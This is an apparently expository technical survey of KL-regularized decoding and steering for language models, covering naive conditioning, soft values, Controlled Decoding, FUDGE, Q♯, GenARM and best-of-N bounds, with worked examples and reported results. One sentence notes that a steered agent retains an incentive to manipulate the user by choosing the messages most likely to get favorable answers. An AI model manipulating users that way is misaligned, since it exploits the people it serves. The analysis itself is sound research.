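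The effect is most dangerous when disasters are rare. Suppose a command has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise, and the alternative is again a safe 2. Under naive conditioning, the agent issues the command 71% of the time, because the disaster contributes almost nothing to the average of exp(reward). It would still be 71% if the −100 were minus a million. If the environment's probabilities are held fixed, the agent issues the command about once in 11,000 decisions.

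Levine attributes the problem to an unrealistic assumption about control. Exact inference in effect lets the agent change the environment's probabilities, subject to a penalty that depends on how far it moves them. The agent can therefore remove a 10% chance of disaster for only a small penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise calls the resulting optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

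### Holding the environment fixed

The fix is to search only among policies that leave the environment's probabilities unchanged. Levine derives this restricted search as structured variational inference, which approximates a posterior as closely as possible within a limited family of distributions.

The objective doesn't need to change. The log ratio of a transcript is the sum of the log ratios of its parts. Parts that come from the environment have the same probability under the steered and reference policies, so their log ratios are zero and only the model's own choices contribute to the KL divergence over whole transcripts. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states this equivalence for problems without discounting.

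No policy can now produce the tilted distribution over transcripts. In the betting example, beta · log Z is 2.45, but the best achievable objective is 1.51. Closing the 0.94 gap would require making the bet pay off more often, which a policy cannot do.

The values now follow two rules, according to who writes next. Where the model writes, the linear equation from before still holds, so z is the average of its values one token later. Where the environment writes, the soft values average instead, which means that the logarithms of z average:

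log z(prefix) = Σ P(outcome | prefix) · log z(prefix + outcome)

The first rule is linear in z and the second is linear in log z. Together they form a nonlinear system, so the shortcut that made Todorov's problems easy no longer works. For the bet, the second rule gives the correct value, log z = 0.1 · 5 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.5. Using the first rule throughout would give 2.76. This error always favors the gamble, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. When beta is large compared with the spread of rewards, the excess is roughly the variance of the outcomes divided by 2 · beta.

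In pure text, one can estimate the desirability by sampling completions and averaging exp(reward/beta). When transcripts include random tool outputs, the same procedure converges to the naive value instead, and a network trained on those averages overrates gambles. A correct estimate must first find the soft value after each possible tool output, then average these values over the outputs. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives such a recursion for models that use external tools to solve math problems. At each turn, the optimal policy is still the reference model's probabilities tilted by an exponentiated value.

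Holding a user fixed means holding fixed how the user responds to each message. The agent can no longer count on a favorable answer to a message that rarely gets one. It can still choose the message most likely to get a favorable answer, so it keeps whatever incentive it had to manipulate the user.

### What survives of the regret identity

After this correction, steering can still be treated as sampling, but the target is now the distribution of transcripts that the best policy would produce in the same environment. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves that the regret of any policy is beta times the KL divergence between the distribution of transcripts it produces and this target. In the betting example, naive conditioning falls 0.60 short of the optimum, and the divergence between the two policies is 0.60 nats.

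If rewards for text lie between 0 and R, the tilted distribution multiplies a response's probability by at most exp(R/beta), so the reference model already gives every likely response some minimum probability. Liu notes that this useful bound fails when transitions are random. In pure text, the soft values along a response cancel, except for the first and last. In a transcript, each environment step leaves a difference between the expected value and the value that resulted. These differences add up over a run of bad luck, and the optimal policy can then give the transcript a much higher probability than the reference model does.

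Liu proves a weaker guarantee instead. If an event has probability P under the optimal policy, its probability under the reference policy is at least a constant times a power of P, and the exponent grows as steering gets stronger. If the exponent were 2, an event that happens once in a thousand optimal runs might appear only about once in a million reference runs. Data collected with the reference model can therefore miss rare but important situations, even when the optimal policy would encounter them regularly.

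### Conditioning on real success

Conditioning on luck is not always harmful, and the harm in the betting example comes partly from the exponential. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies the common practice of training an agent to imitate the actions in its own successful runs. Those runs contain both good actions and what Russo calls "lucky draws" from the environment, which the agent can't recreate. Even so, Russo proves that when success is a real pass-or-fail outcome and the imitation is exact, the new policy succeeds at least as often as the old one.

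The reason is that a real success probability is already an average over the environment's outcomes. In the bet example, dividing each reward by 5 turns it into a probability of success. The bet then succeeds 10% of the time and the safe action 40%, so bets make up 20% of successes. The imaginary test behind the tilted distribution always passes a win but passes a safe reward of 2 only 5% of the time. This test distorts the reward, and conditioning on it favors actions whose results vary widely.

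Other proxies for success can cause the same problem, such as counting a run as successful if its reward exceeds some threshold. With a threshold just above 2, every success in the example comes from betting, so the imitator would always bet. In a simulation with 100 actions, Russo finds that moderately high thresholds improve results more than faithful success labels do, because they favor a reliably good action more strongly. Raising the threshold too far favors volatile actions with poor average rewards, and performance falls below that of the original policy.

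Faithful conditioning is safe but can be very slow. With two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, it raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

### Do current agent methods respect the distinction?

Most recent methods that choose actions by value search only over actions and don't select the environment's responses. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes a line of work in which a critic estimates how well the agent will do after each candidate action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Best-of-Q* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that operate websites, ranking actions proposed by a vision-language model. A critic that correctly predicts average reward would value the bet at 0.5. These methods pick the top action instead of sampling from a tilted policy, so they don't compute the KL-regularized optimum, but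 they have no built-in bias toward actions that need luck to succeed.

Work on training agents makes the same distinction between what the agent generates and what the environment returns. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which also concerns web agents, defines its KL penalty over the agent's actions alone. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) includes the environment's text in the context but not in the probability that training adjusts.

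Methods that borrow posterior samplers from text generation need more care. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) plans for agents in text-based household, shopping and science tasks. Its method is modeled on twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many candidate texts in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones. Here, each candidate is an imagined future containing the agent's actions and a language model's predictions of what the agent will observe. The method gives more weight to futures that seem to make progress, resamples them, and then takes the first action of a randomly chosen remaining future.

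An imagined future can survive because its actions are good or because its predicted observations are lucky, and the weights do not distinguish between the two. This does little harm when there is a single yes-or-no judgment of progress, because an action's average weight rises in proportion to its probability of making progress. But over several steps the weights multiply, so a plan that occasionally goes very well can outlast a steadier plan with the same average progress, which is the preference for gambles from the betting example.

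NeSyFS nevertheless completes 93.6% of the household tasks with GPT-5, against 78.2% for a standard agent that reasons before each action. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planner's optimism, because NeSyFS also includes a structured memory and a module that checks proposed actions. Optimism also does little harm in such games, because an agent that wrongly predicts a mug is in a drawer opens the drawer and then looks elsewhere. It would do more harm in an agent that deletes files or sends money.

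A planner can keep the parallel search and avoid the bias by averaging over several predicted observations for each action before comparing actions. The bias also depends on the approximation. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) compares planners that treat action as inference. Varying only the policy leaves the environment's predicted behavior unchanged, but a looser variant that also infers this behavior again biases the inferred transitions toward high-value states.

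## The next-token rule and its common approximation

When the model writes all of the text, the desirabilities give the best steering rule for every token:

steered(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) · z(prefix + token) / z(prefix)

The next-token rule is the optimal controller derived earlier, which samples exactly from the tilted distribution. The decoder multiplies each next-token probability by the desirability of the extended prefix and renormalizes. Equivalently, it adds the extended prefix's soft value, divided by beta, to the token's log-probability before normalizing.

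*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the rule needs the soft value at every prefix the decoder reaches, which rewards for finished responses don't supply directly. Many decoders keep the form of the rule but replace the soft value with the expected-reward value, the plain average reward over the reference model's completions. This average is easier to learn but leads to a different policy.

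### Optimal for one steered token

The best-known decoder of this kind is Controlled Decoding, which Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, developed at Google DeepMind. Write V(prefix) for the expected-reward value. At each prefix, the method looks for the next-token distribution π that maximizes

average of V(prefix + token) under π − V(prefix) − beta · KL(π ‖ p)

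where both π and p are distributions over the next token only. The first two terms together are the advantage, the gain in average reward from choosing the next token with π instead of p. The advantage of the reference model itself is zero. Theorem 2.1 of the paper proves that the unique maximum is

π(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) · exp( V(prefix + token) / beta )

The proof follows the same steps as Todorov's derivation of the optimal controller.

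V is the value when the unsteered reference model writes everything after the next token. The theorem therefore describes the best policy for a decoder that steers only the next token. Controlled Decoding steers every token, so its values describe the reference model's continuations rather than its own.

In their abstract, Mudgal and colleagues promise "provably sampling from a solution to the RL objective", meaning the per-token objective above. They call this objective "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind RLHF. They also note that they evaluate their method by sequence-level KL divergence, which favors competitors trained directly to optimize the tradeoff between reward and that divergence.

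### What the average leaves out

The soft value is never below the expected-reward value, because of the same inequality (Jensen's) that made naive conditioning overrate gambles. When beta is large compared with the spread of rewards, the gap again depends on their variance:

soft value ≈ expected-reward value + (variance of the reward) / (2 · beta)

The variance is over the reference model's completions of the prefix. A prefix whose completions vary in reward is worth more than its average reward because later steering can favor the good ones.

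Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write token A or token B. A leads to a reward of 1. B leads to a reward of 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise to 0, depending on the model's next token. At beta = 1, the desirability is e ≈ 2.72 for A and 0.25 · e³ + 0.75 ≈ 5.77 for B, so the exact rule picks A with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 5.77), or 32%. The approximation uses the average reward, which is only 0.75 after B, so it compares e with exp(0.75) ≈ 2.12 and picks A 56% of the time.

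| | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | – | 50% | 0.88 |
| Expected-reward value | 1 | 0.75 | 56% | 1.32 |
| Soft value | 1 | 1.75 | 32% | 1.45 |

The two steered policies are identical after B because the next token determines the reward, leaving no later tokens to average over. Both raise the probability of getting 3 from 25% to 87%. The approximation's error occurs one token earlier, where it values B as if that probability would stay at 25%. The resulting loss of 0.12 equals the KL divergence of the approximate policy from the exact one, which follows from the regret identity at beta = 1.

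The average reward was the right value for the bet in the previous section because the environment alone decided the outcome, whereas here the decoder controls the token that decides it.

The two rules nearly agree when beta is large. At beta = 10, the exact rule picks A 50.4% of the time and the approximation picks it 50.6% of the time. Below a beta of about 3.8, B is more likely under the exact rule, while A is more likely under the approximation at every beta. Strengthening the steering by lowering beta to 0.5 moves the probability of A in opposite directions, to 7% under the exact rule and 62% under the approximation.

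The rules also agree at the last token. At earlier tokens, they agree wherever the gap between the two values is the same for every candidate token, because renormalizing removes a shared constant. For example, if the rewards after each candidate token are normally distributed with the same variance, both rules give the same next-token probabilities.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Q♯* that the approximation can fail even at finding high reward. In their example, the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and the right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. As beta approaches zero, the expected-reward rule always goes left and earns 0.1, while the exact rule goes right and earns 1.

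They add that the expected-reward rule can also end up further from the reference model if that model rarely goes left. However, their figure for the exact rule counts only the choice of branch and omits the log 20, or about 3 nats, added by finding the reward of 1 within the right-hand branch. The expected-reward rule therefore has the larger divergence only if the reference model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

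### Pass-or-fail targets

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, avoided this problem by steering toward a property that a finished text either has or lacks, such as being formal. Bayes' rule gives

P(token | prefix, success) ∝ P(success | prefix + token) · p(token | prefix)

In FUDGE, the weight is the probability that the reference model will complete the text successfully, which is the desirability for a hard constraint. FUDGE multiplies the reference model's next-token probability by this weight rather than by the exponential of an average, so the rule is exact if the success probabilities are exact.

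In FUDGE, Yang and Klein label every prefix of a training text with the outcome of the whole text and train a small classifier on the pairs. The classifier learns to predict whether the finished text will have the desired property, whereas earlier methods of this type mostly checked whether the text already had it. FUDGE can therefore steer toward a rhyme several words ahead.

In one test, Yang and Klein had GPT-2 Medium complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the line before, and end a sentence. They trained three classifiers on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium and added their log probabilities, assuming the three requirements were independent given the prefix. FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time, a fine-tuned model 21%, and the unsteered model never. Shakespeare's lines passed 45% of the time, which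 mostly shows how narrow the test was.

FUDGE does not guarantee success, because the classifiers make errors and the decoder considers only the 200 most likely tokens. Multiplying the classifiers' scores by a constant could strengthen the steering, but Yang and Klein chose not to do this because it departs from Bayes' rule.

A milder target gives passing responses a reward of 1 and failing ones a reward of 0, with a finite beta. If s is the success probability of a prefix, its desirability is

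z = 1 + s · (exp(1/beta) − 1)

so a classifier for s is still all the decoder needs. Putting s into the expected-reward rule gives the weight exp(s/beta) instead, which can be too timid or too aggressive. At beta = 0.1, raising s from 1% to 5% should multiply a token's weight by 5, but the expected-reward rule multiplies it by 1.5. Raising s from 50% to 90% should multiply the weight by 1.8, and the expected-reward rule multiplies it by 55.

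Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give a separate reason for using two-valued rewards. They prove that when rewards must lie between zero and a fixed maximum, the reward that serves the user best under a KL penalty gives the maximum to responses above a prompt-specific threshold and zero to those below it. With such a reward, the decoder again needs only one probability per prefix.

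The two rules differ again when the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, which Mudgal and colleagues use for helpfulness and harmlessness. If half of a prefix's completions score 0.99 on such a classifier and half score 0.01, the prefix's desirability at beta = 1 is the average score, 0.50. The expected-reward rule averages the logarithms before exponentiating, which gives a weight of about 0.10.

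### Learning the values

The simplest way to learn a value is regression. The developer draws responses from the reference model, scores them, and trains a network to predict the final score from each prefix. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label, so labeling prefixes with the reward gives the expected-reward value. Labeling them with exp(reward/beta) gives the desirability, as Rohatgi and colleagues describe. Exponential labels make the regression harder because a few of them can be enormous. At beta = 0.1, a reward of 1 becomes a label of about 22,000, while a reward of 0 becomes 1.

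Mudgal and colleagues call regression on the plain reward CD-FUDGE, although it uses the exponential of the average reward, whereas FUDGE multiplies by a success probability. Their alternative, CD-Q, learns by bootstrapping. It trains the prediction for a prefix to match the average of the network's predictions one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the response. CD-Q can learn from texts that the reference model did not write, though it needs that model's next-token probabilities. Like CD-FUDGE, it estimates the expected-reward value.

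Bootstrapping can target the soft value if we average the exponentials of the predictions, instead of the predictions themselves, and then take the logarithm. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* uses a related update to fine-tune models. The paper proves that repeating the update converges to the current policy's value, including the KL penalties. The method then improves the policy by tilting the reference model with that value.

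Q♯ learns the soft value without bootstrapping. It trains a network to predict the full distribution of final rewards from each prefix, then uses that distribution to compute the average of exp(reward/beta). The predicted distribution does not depend on beta, so the same network works for every steering strength. For pass-or-fail rewards, the distribution reduces to a single success probability.

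Zhou and colleagues also change which prefixes the network is trained on. A network trained only on the reference model's texts may be inaccurate on prefixes that steering makes common. Q♯ therefore generates the beginning of a response with the current steered model, switches to the reference model at a random point, and records the final reward. The training prefixes then resemble those that occur during decoding, and the completions still come from the reference model, as the definition of desirability requires.

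### Rewards built from token probabilities

Controlled Decoding and Q♯ both train a value network on scored responses. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, learn token-level guidance directly from human preferences between responses. Their autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and a response's reward is the sum of the log probabilities π_r gives to its tokens. Training makes this sum higher for the response that people preferred. The decoder then samples from

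steered(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) · π_r(token | prefix)^(1/beta)

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can take this form, up to a constant for each prompt that does not affect the tilted distribution. Their proof concerns complete responses, but the decoder renormalizes at every token. The size of this adjustment generally varies with the prefix, so the decoder's samples may not follow the tilted distribution even when the reward is perfect.

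If the training scale is 1 and the fit to preferences is perfect, π_r gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward). Its probability for a next token is then proportional to the sum of exp(reward) over all completions, without weighting them by their probability under the reference model. So π_r represents the soft value for a reference model that gives every response the same probability.

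In the A/B example, the sums are e for A and e³ + 1 for B, so GenARM picks A 11% of the time instead of the correct 32%. If A could end in ten ways, all with reward 1, GenARM would pick it 56% of the time, even though A would be no more desirable than before.

Xu and colleagues offer a compatible interpretation. Under a somewhat different model of how people form preferences, log π_r is the advantage function of a maximum-entropy problem, which rewards the policy for randomness instead of closeness to a reference model. The exact rule requires the log ratio of a token's steered and reference probabilities to equal the change in soft value divided by beta. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) warns that an arbitrary model used to score tokens need not satisfy this condition.

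GenARM nevertheless worked well in practice. Xu and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. GenARM beat ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, in 65% of comparisons and lost 26%. It beat Transfer-Q, which scores each candidate token by writing out a continuation, in 66% and lost 28%. It performed about as well as DPO, a standard fine-tuning method, winning 48% and losing 45%. Generating 128 tokens took 7 seconds with GenARM and 131 seconds with Transfer-Q.

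A 7-billion-parameter reward model also steered a 70-billion-parameter model, closing more than 70% of the gap between the larger model and its DPO-tuned version. GenARM balances several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by training a separate reward model for each and combining their next-token probabilities with adjustable weights. Two later methods, *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026), aim to cover all the objectives with a single reward model.

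### Controlled Decoding's experiments

Mudgal and colleagues used a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, both as the reference model and as the starting point for the value network. They tested three rewards: reply length, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summary quality. They compared their method with best-of-N and three fine-tuning methods, PPO, DPO and IPO.

They also tried two decoders. The tokenwise decoder applies the rule from their theorem. The blockwise decoder samples several continuations of a fixed number of tokens from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats. Blockwise decoding produced most of the best results, although the theorem does not cover it.

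When the reward was reply length, tokenwise decoding achieved a better tradeoff between reward and KL divergence than any of the three fine-tuning methods. Blockwise decoding with CD-Q, choosing among 6 continuations at a time, matched best-of-N with 50 full responses. Blockwise decoding with CD-FUDGE did much worse, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect its noisier length predictions were the cause. The KL figures for the blockwise methods and best-of-N are upper bounds calculated from a formula, not measurements.

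Length is an easy reward to predict. On helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge, tokenwise decoding improved little on the other methods. Blockwise decoding helped substantially but did not match best-of-N. The value networks agreed with human preferences on only 63% of test pairs of finished responses, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. On summaries, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-N. Shorter blocks generally gave worse tradeoffs.

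The evidence for the method's flexibility was stronger. Value networks trained for PaLM 2-XXS worked on two other PaLM 2 models without retraining, performing about as well as best-of-N on those models. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer. A length penalty at decoding time removed the extra length but lowered the win rate.

Blockwise CD-Q also combined well with fine-tuning. On a DPO-tuned model, it needed 8 continuations per block to reach a tradeoff that took 32 on the original model. With equal sampling budgets, blockwise CD-Q on the original model beat best-of-N on a DPO-tuned model for length. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues compared the two methods on the same DPO-tuned model and found them about equal.

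They report inconsistent effects on safety, and write that applying alignment techniques there "needs to be done with extreme caution".

### Soft values against average rewards

Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with Controlled Decoding on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and MATH (high-school math competition problems). The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A 1-billion-parameter value network steered 8-billion-parameter reference models.

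| Problems and reference model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy and KL, Controlled Decoding | Accuracy and KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8%, 6.4 nats | 78.4%, 2.7 nats |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5%, 7.4 nats | 85.1%, 3.7 nats |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9%, 15.3 nats | 27.1%, 7.1 nats |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3%, 26.8 nats | 46.7%, 8.7 nats |

Q♯ is slightly more accurate in every row and stays much closer to the reference model. Controlled Decoding's larger divergence fits the calculation above, in which exp(s/beta) is far too sensitive to differences between good prefixes. As Zhou and colleagues lowered beta on GSM8K, Controlled Decoding's divergence grew rapidly, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unsteered model.

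The accuracy differences are harder to attribute because Q♯ also uses a different loss and collects data from the steered model. In a separate test on validation problems, replacing Q♯'s loss with squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2 points on MATH. These drops are larger than Q♯'s lead over Controlled Decoding with the same reference models.

Both methods came close to perfect accuracy on a synthetic task, finding a path through a star-shaped graph. Only one first step leads to the goal, so the average reward and the soft value favor the same step.

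Q♯'s results are also far from the theoretical optimum. Zhou and colleagues used beta = 0.1, so with Llama 3.1 on GSM8K the KL divergence of 3.7 nats subtracts 0.37 from the KL-regularized objective, while accuracy rises by only 0.022. The objective is about 0.48 for Q♯ and 0.83 for the unsteered model, and Q♯ also scores below the unsteered model in the other three rows. These figures are rough because the decoders sampled at a reduced temperature and cut off unlikely tokens. Steering with exact soft values could never do worse than not steering, so the learned values probably contain sizable errors, which can grow with the length of the response.

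### Better training data and fewer interventions

Other recent work has tried to improve the value network or to use it less often. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced iterative value refinement, which trains a value network on several responses per prompt, steers with it, and retrains it on the steered responses. On a dialogue task with a Llama 3 model, GPT-4 preferred the steered replies to the unsteered ones 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a FUDGE-style value network and 72.5% for DPO. In a separate search-based test on the same task, retraining raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1. On summaries, it added only 0.05.

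Liu and colleagues argue that values learned from the reference model's samples are inaccurate because the optimal policy produces different text. This is a good reason to train on prefixes from steered text, but their method also takes the completions from steered text and labels each prefix with the plain reward, without subtracting the KL penalty. With a perfectly steered model, the method would value B in the A/B example at 2.61, well above its soft value of 1.75. The rule would then pick A 17% of the time and reach an objective of 1.38. That is higher than the 1.32 reached by the expected-reward rule, which undervalues B.

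They also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Searching with the value network raised the share of safe responses from 92.9% to as much as 97.5% for a safety-trained Llama 3 model, and from 65.3% to 86.2% for a version with its safeguards removed. An automated classifier judged the responses to 200 test prompts.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* steers only where the reference model's next-token distribution has high entropy. Across several Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the highest rewards usually came from steering 20% to 80% of tokens, and steering the rest often made responses worse. Steering about 20% of tokens usually matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation.

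With exact soft values, skipping tokens could only lower the KL-regularized objective. The paper attributes the benefit of skipping partly to noise in the value network, which can do harm at every token it influences. The network's training also requires only that its average prediction over a response match the reward, so very different sets of prefix values can fit the same data equally well. This training method still worked better than training every prefix to predict the reward. For Qwen3-1.7B with every token steered, it raised the average reward on harmful prompts from 13.0 to 16.3.

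Uncertainty is an imperfect guide to where steering matters. In the lamp example at beta = 1, the most important decision comes after "Try", where the exact rule raises the probability of "the" from 1.1% to 18%. The reference model is almost certain to write "again" there, so the entropy is about 0.06. A decoder using the best threshold from the experiments, around 1.0, would leave that token unsteered.

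## The tradeoff between reward and closeness to the reference model

Average reward and KL divergence from the reference model together summarize how well a decoder steers. For a given prompt, each value of beta defines one tilted distribution, whose average reward and divergence give one point on a curve called the reward–KL frontier. No steered model can achieve the same average reward as a point on this curve with less divergence.

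The regret identity proves this in one step. Suppose a model q has the same average reward as the tilted distribution. Its objective is lower by beta · KL(q ‖ tilted). Since the rewards are equal, the whole shortfall must come from the KL penalty, and dividing by beta gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(tilted ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ tilted)

The last term is zero only if q is the tilted distribution. Any other model with the same reward is further from the reference model, by exactly its divergence from the tilted distribution.

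A model that nearly reaches the frontier must also resemble the tilted distribution. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model diverges no further from the reference model than the tilted distribution does, and its average reward is at most ε below the tilted distribution's, then its divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/beta. This guarantee weakens as beta shrinks and steering gets stronger. At beta = 0.1, a reward shortfall of 0.05 allows a divergence of up to half a nat.

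### What one more nat buys

Let lambda = 1/beta, so that a larger lambda means stronger steering, and let R be the average reward under the tilted distribution. Z is the reference model's average of exp(lambda · r), so differentiating its logarithm gives R:

d(log Z)/d(lambda) = average of r · exp(lambda · r) under p / Z = R

Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution:

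dR/d(lambda) = variance of r

Expected reward therefore rises with lambda at a rate equal to the reward's variance. The log ratio of a response is lambda · r − log Z, so the KL divergence is lambda · R − log Z. Its derivative is R + lambda · variance − R, or lambda · variance. Dividing one rate by the other gives the slope of the frontier:

dR/d(KL) = 1/lambda = beta

At the margin, one more nat buys beta units of reward. The frontier gets flatter as steering gets stronger, because beta falls along it.

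The lamp example shows both rates.

| Model | Average reward | Variance of the reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Tilted, beta = 2 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Tilted, beta = 1 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Tilted, beta = 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.40 | 2.84 |
| Always "Try the fuse" | 3 | 0 | 4.61 |

Lowering beta from 1 to 0.5 adds 1.65 units of reward for 2.51 nats of KL divergence. That is 0.66 units per nat, which lies between the two values of beta, as expected. Lowering beta further, until the best reply is certain, adds only 0.41 units per nat. Weak steering does little here because rewards hardly vary under the reference model. The variance grows once the best reply is no longer rare, and falls to zero when that reply is certain.

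The slope also determines how to divide a KL budget between prompts. If one prompt had a beta of 2 and another a beta of 1, moving a little divergence from the second to the first would raise the total reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) limits the KL divergence averaged over prompts, and the optimum uses the same beta for every prompt. The divergence still differs between prompts because the reward varies more for some than for others.

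### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the mean by lambda · σ² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence is lambda² · σ²/2, and eliminating lambda gives

gain in average reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

Doubling the gain in reward requires four times the divergence. With σ = 1, a gain of one unit requires half a nat, two units require 2 nats, and four units require 8 nats.

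Mroueh proves that no steered model can gain more than this if the reference model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with parameter σ. The proof starts from the fact that the KL-regularized objective can't exceed beta · log Z. Measuring rewards from their mean, this gives

lambda · gain − KL ≤ log of the average of exp(lambda · (r − mean)) ≤ lambda² · σ²/2

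for every positive lambda, and choosing lambda = √(2 · KL)/σ gives the result. The limit comes from the reference model's rewards, so a better algorithm can't raise it. Heavier tails can. For a class called sub-gamma, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

For skewed rewards, the σ in this bound can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the lamp example the standard deviation is 0.41, so the formula for normally distributed rewards gives a gain of 0.33 at 0.33 nats. The actual gain is 0.51, because one of the reference model's rare replies has an unusually high reward.

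Mroueh notes that earlier experiments had found the same square-root growth in the reward being optimized, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N.

### Best-of-N and its KL bound

Best-of-N needs no value function. It scores only finished responses, and it steers more strongly as N grows. Researchers usually compute its divergence from a formula:

KL(best-of-N ‖ p) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

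This is about 0.19 nats for N = 2, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.91 for N = 1,000.

The formula can be derived from the rank u of each response, which is its reward percentile under the reference model, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If there are no ties, the rank of a single response is uniformly distributed, and the highest of N ranks has density N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence of the highest rank's distribution from the uniform one is the average of ln N + (N − 1) · ln u over the highest rank's distribution. The average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

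Real responses are discrete, so each response covers an interval of ranks. Replacing ranks with responses discards the position within the interval, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. Mroueh uses this principle, the data-processing inequality, to prove the bound, and shows that the bound is an equality when rewards are continuous and no two responses have the same reward.

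*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is not exact, although many papers had treated it as exact. In its counterexample, the reference model gives two responses with equal probability, and one is better. As N increases, best-of-N becomes almost certain to return the better response, but its divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

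They also show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 64 and δ = one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. The error becomes large when N is much greater than one over the probability of the best response, because further draws then rarely change which response is returned. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already a loose bound at around N = 20. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the reference probability of the returned response. It tracked the true divergence closely in their tests, but they conjecture, and do not prove, that its average is never below the true divergence.

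The formula can only overstate the divergence, so published comparisons that rely on it, including the Controlled Decoding experiments described earlier, understate how well best-of-N does.

### How close best-of-N comes to the frontier

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, whereas the tilted distribution also uses their size. In the lamp example, raising the reward of "Try the fuse" from 3 to 300 would not change best-of-N.

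With the original rewards, best-of-64 returns "Try the fuse" 47% of the time, "Call the shop" 52% of the time and "Try again later" almost never. Its average reward is 1.95 and its divergence is 2.75 nats. A tilted distribution has the same average reward with a divergence of 2.21 nats. The extra 0.54 nats in best-of-64 come from moving probability from "Try again later" to "Call the shop", which adds little reward.

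For normally distributed rewards, best-of-64 gains about 2.34 standard deviations, and the frontier allows 2.52 for the same 3.17 nats.

Best-of-N does better still when the goal is its win rate, the probability that its response outscores a fresh one from the reference model. The reward is then the rank itself. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most N/(N + 1), since the best of N + 1 responses has an N in N + 1 chance of being among the first N. For N = 64 and no ties, the win rate is 98.5%. A tilted distribution with that win rate has a divergence of 3.1744 nats, compared with 3.1745 for best-of-64.

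Drawing responses until one exceeds a fixed reward threshold achieves the same win rate with a KL divergence of 3.48 nats from the reference model, but needs only about 33 draws on average. A developer who cares more about saving computation than staying close to the reference model may therefore prefer the threshold.

Yang and colleagues give an asymptotic explanation of why best-of-N does so well. They assume that the reference model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. They let N grow as exp(m · δ), which allows best-of-N a divergence of δ nats per token, and compare it with the tilted distribution that has the same allowance. As m grows,

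KL(best-of-N ‖ tilted)/m → 0

Only the divergence per token vanishes, so the total divergence could still grow, for example like the square root of the length. The required number of draws, N, is also very large for ordinary responses. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 draws and a 500-token response needs about 5 × 10²¹.

Their numerical trials did not require long responses. For more than 1,000 outcomes with random probabilities and rewards, the total divergence from the tilted distribution stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. For fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats, a value the lamp example slightly exceeds.

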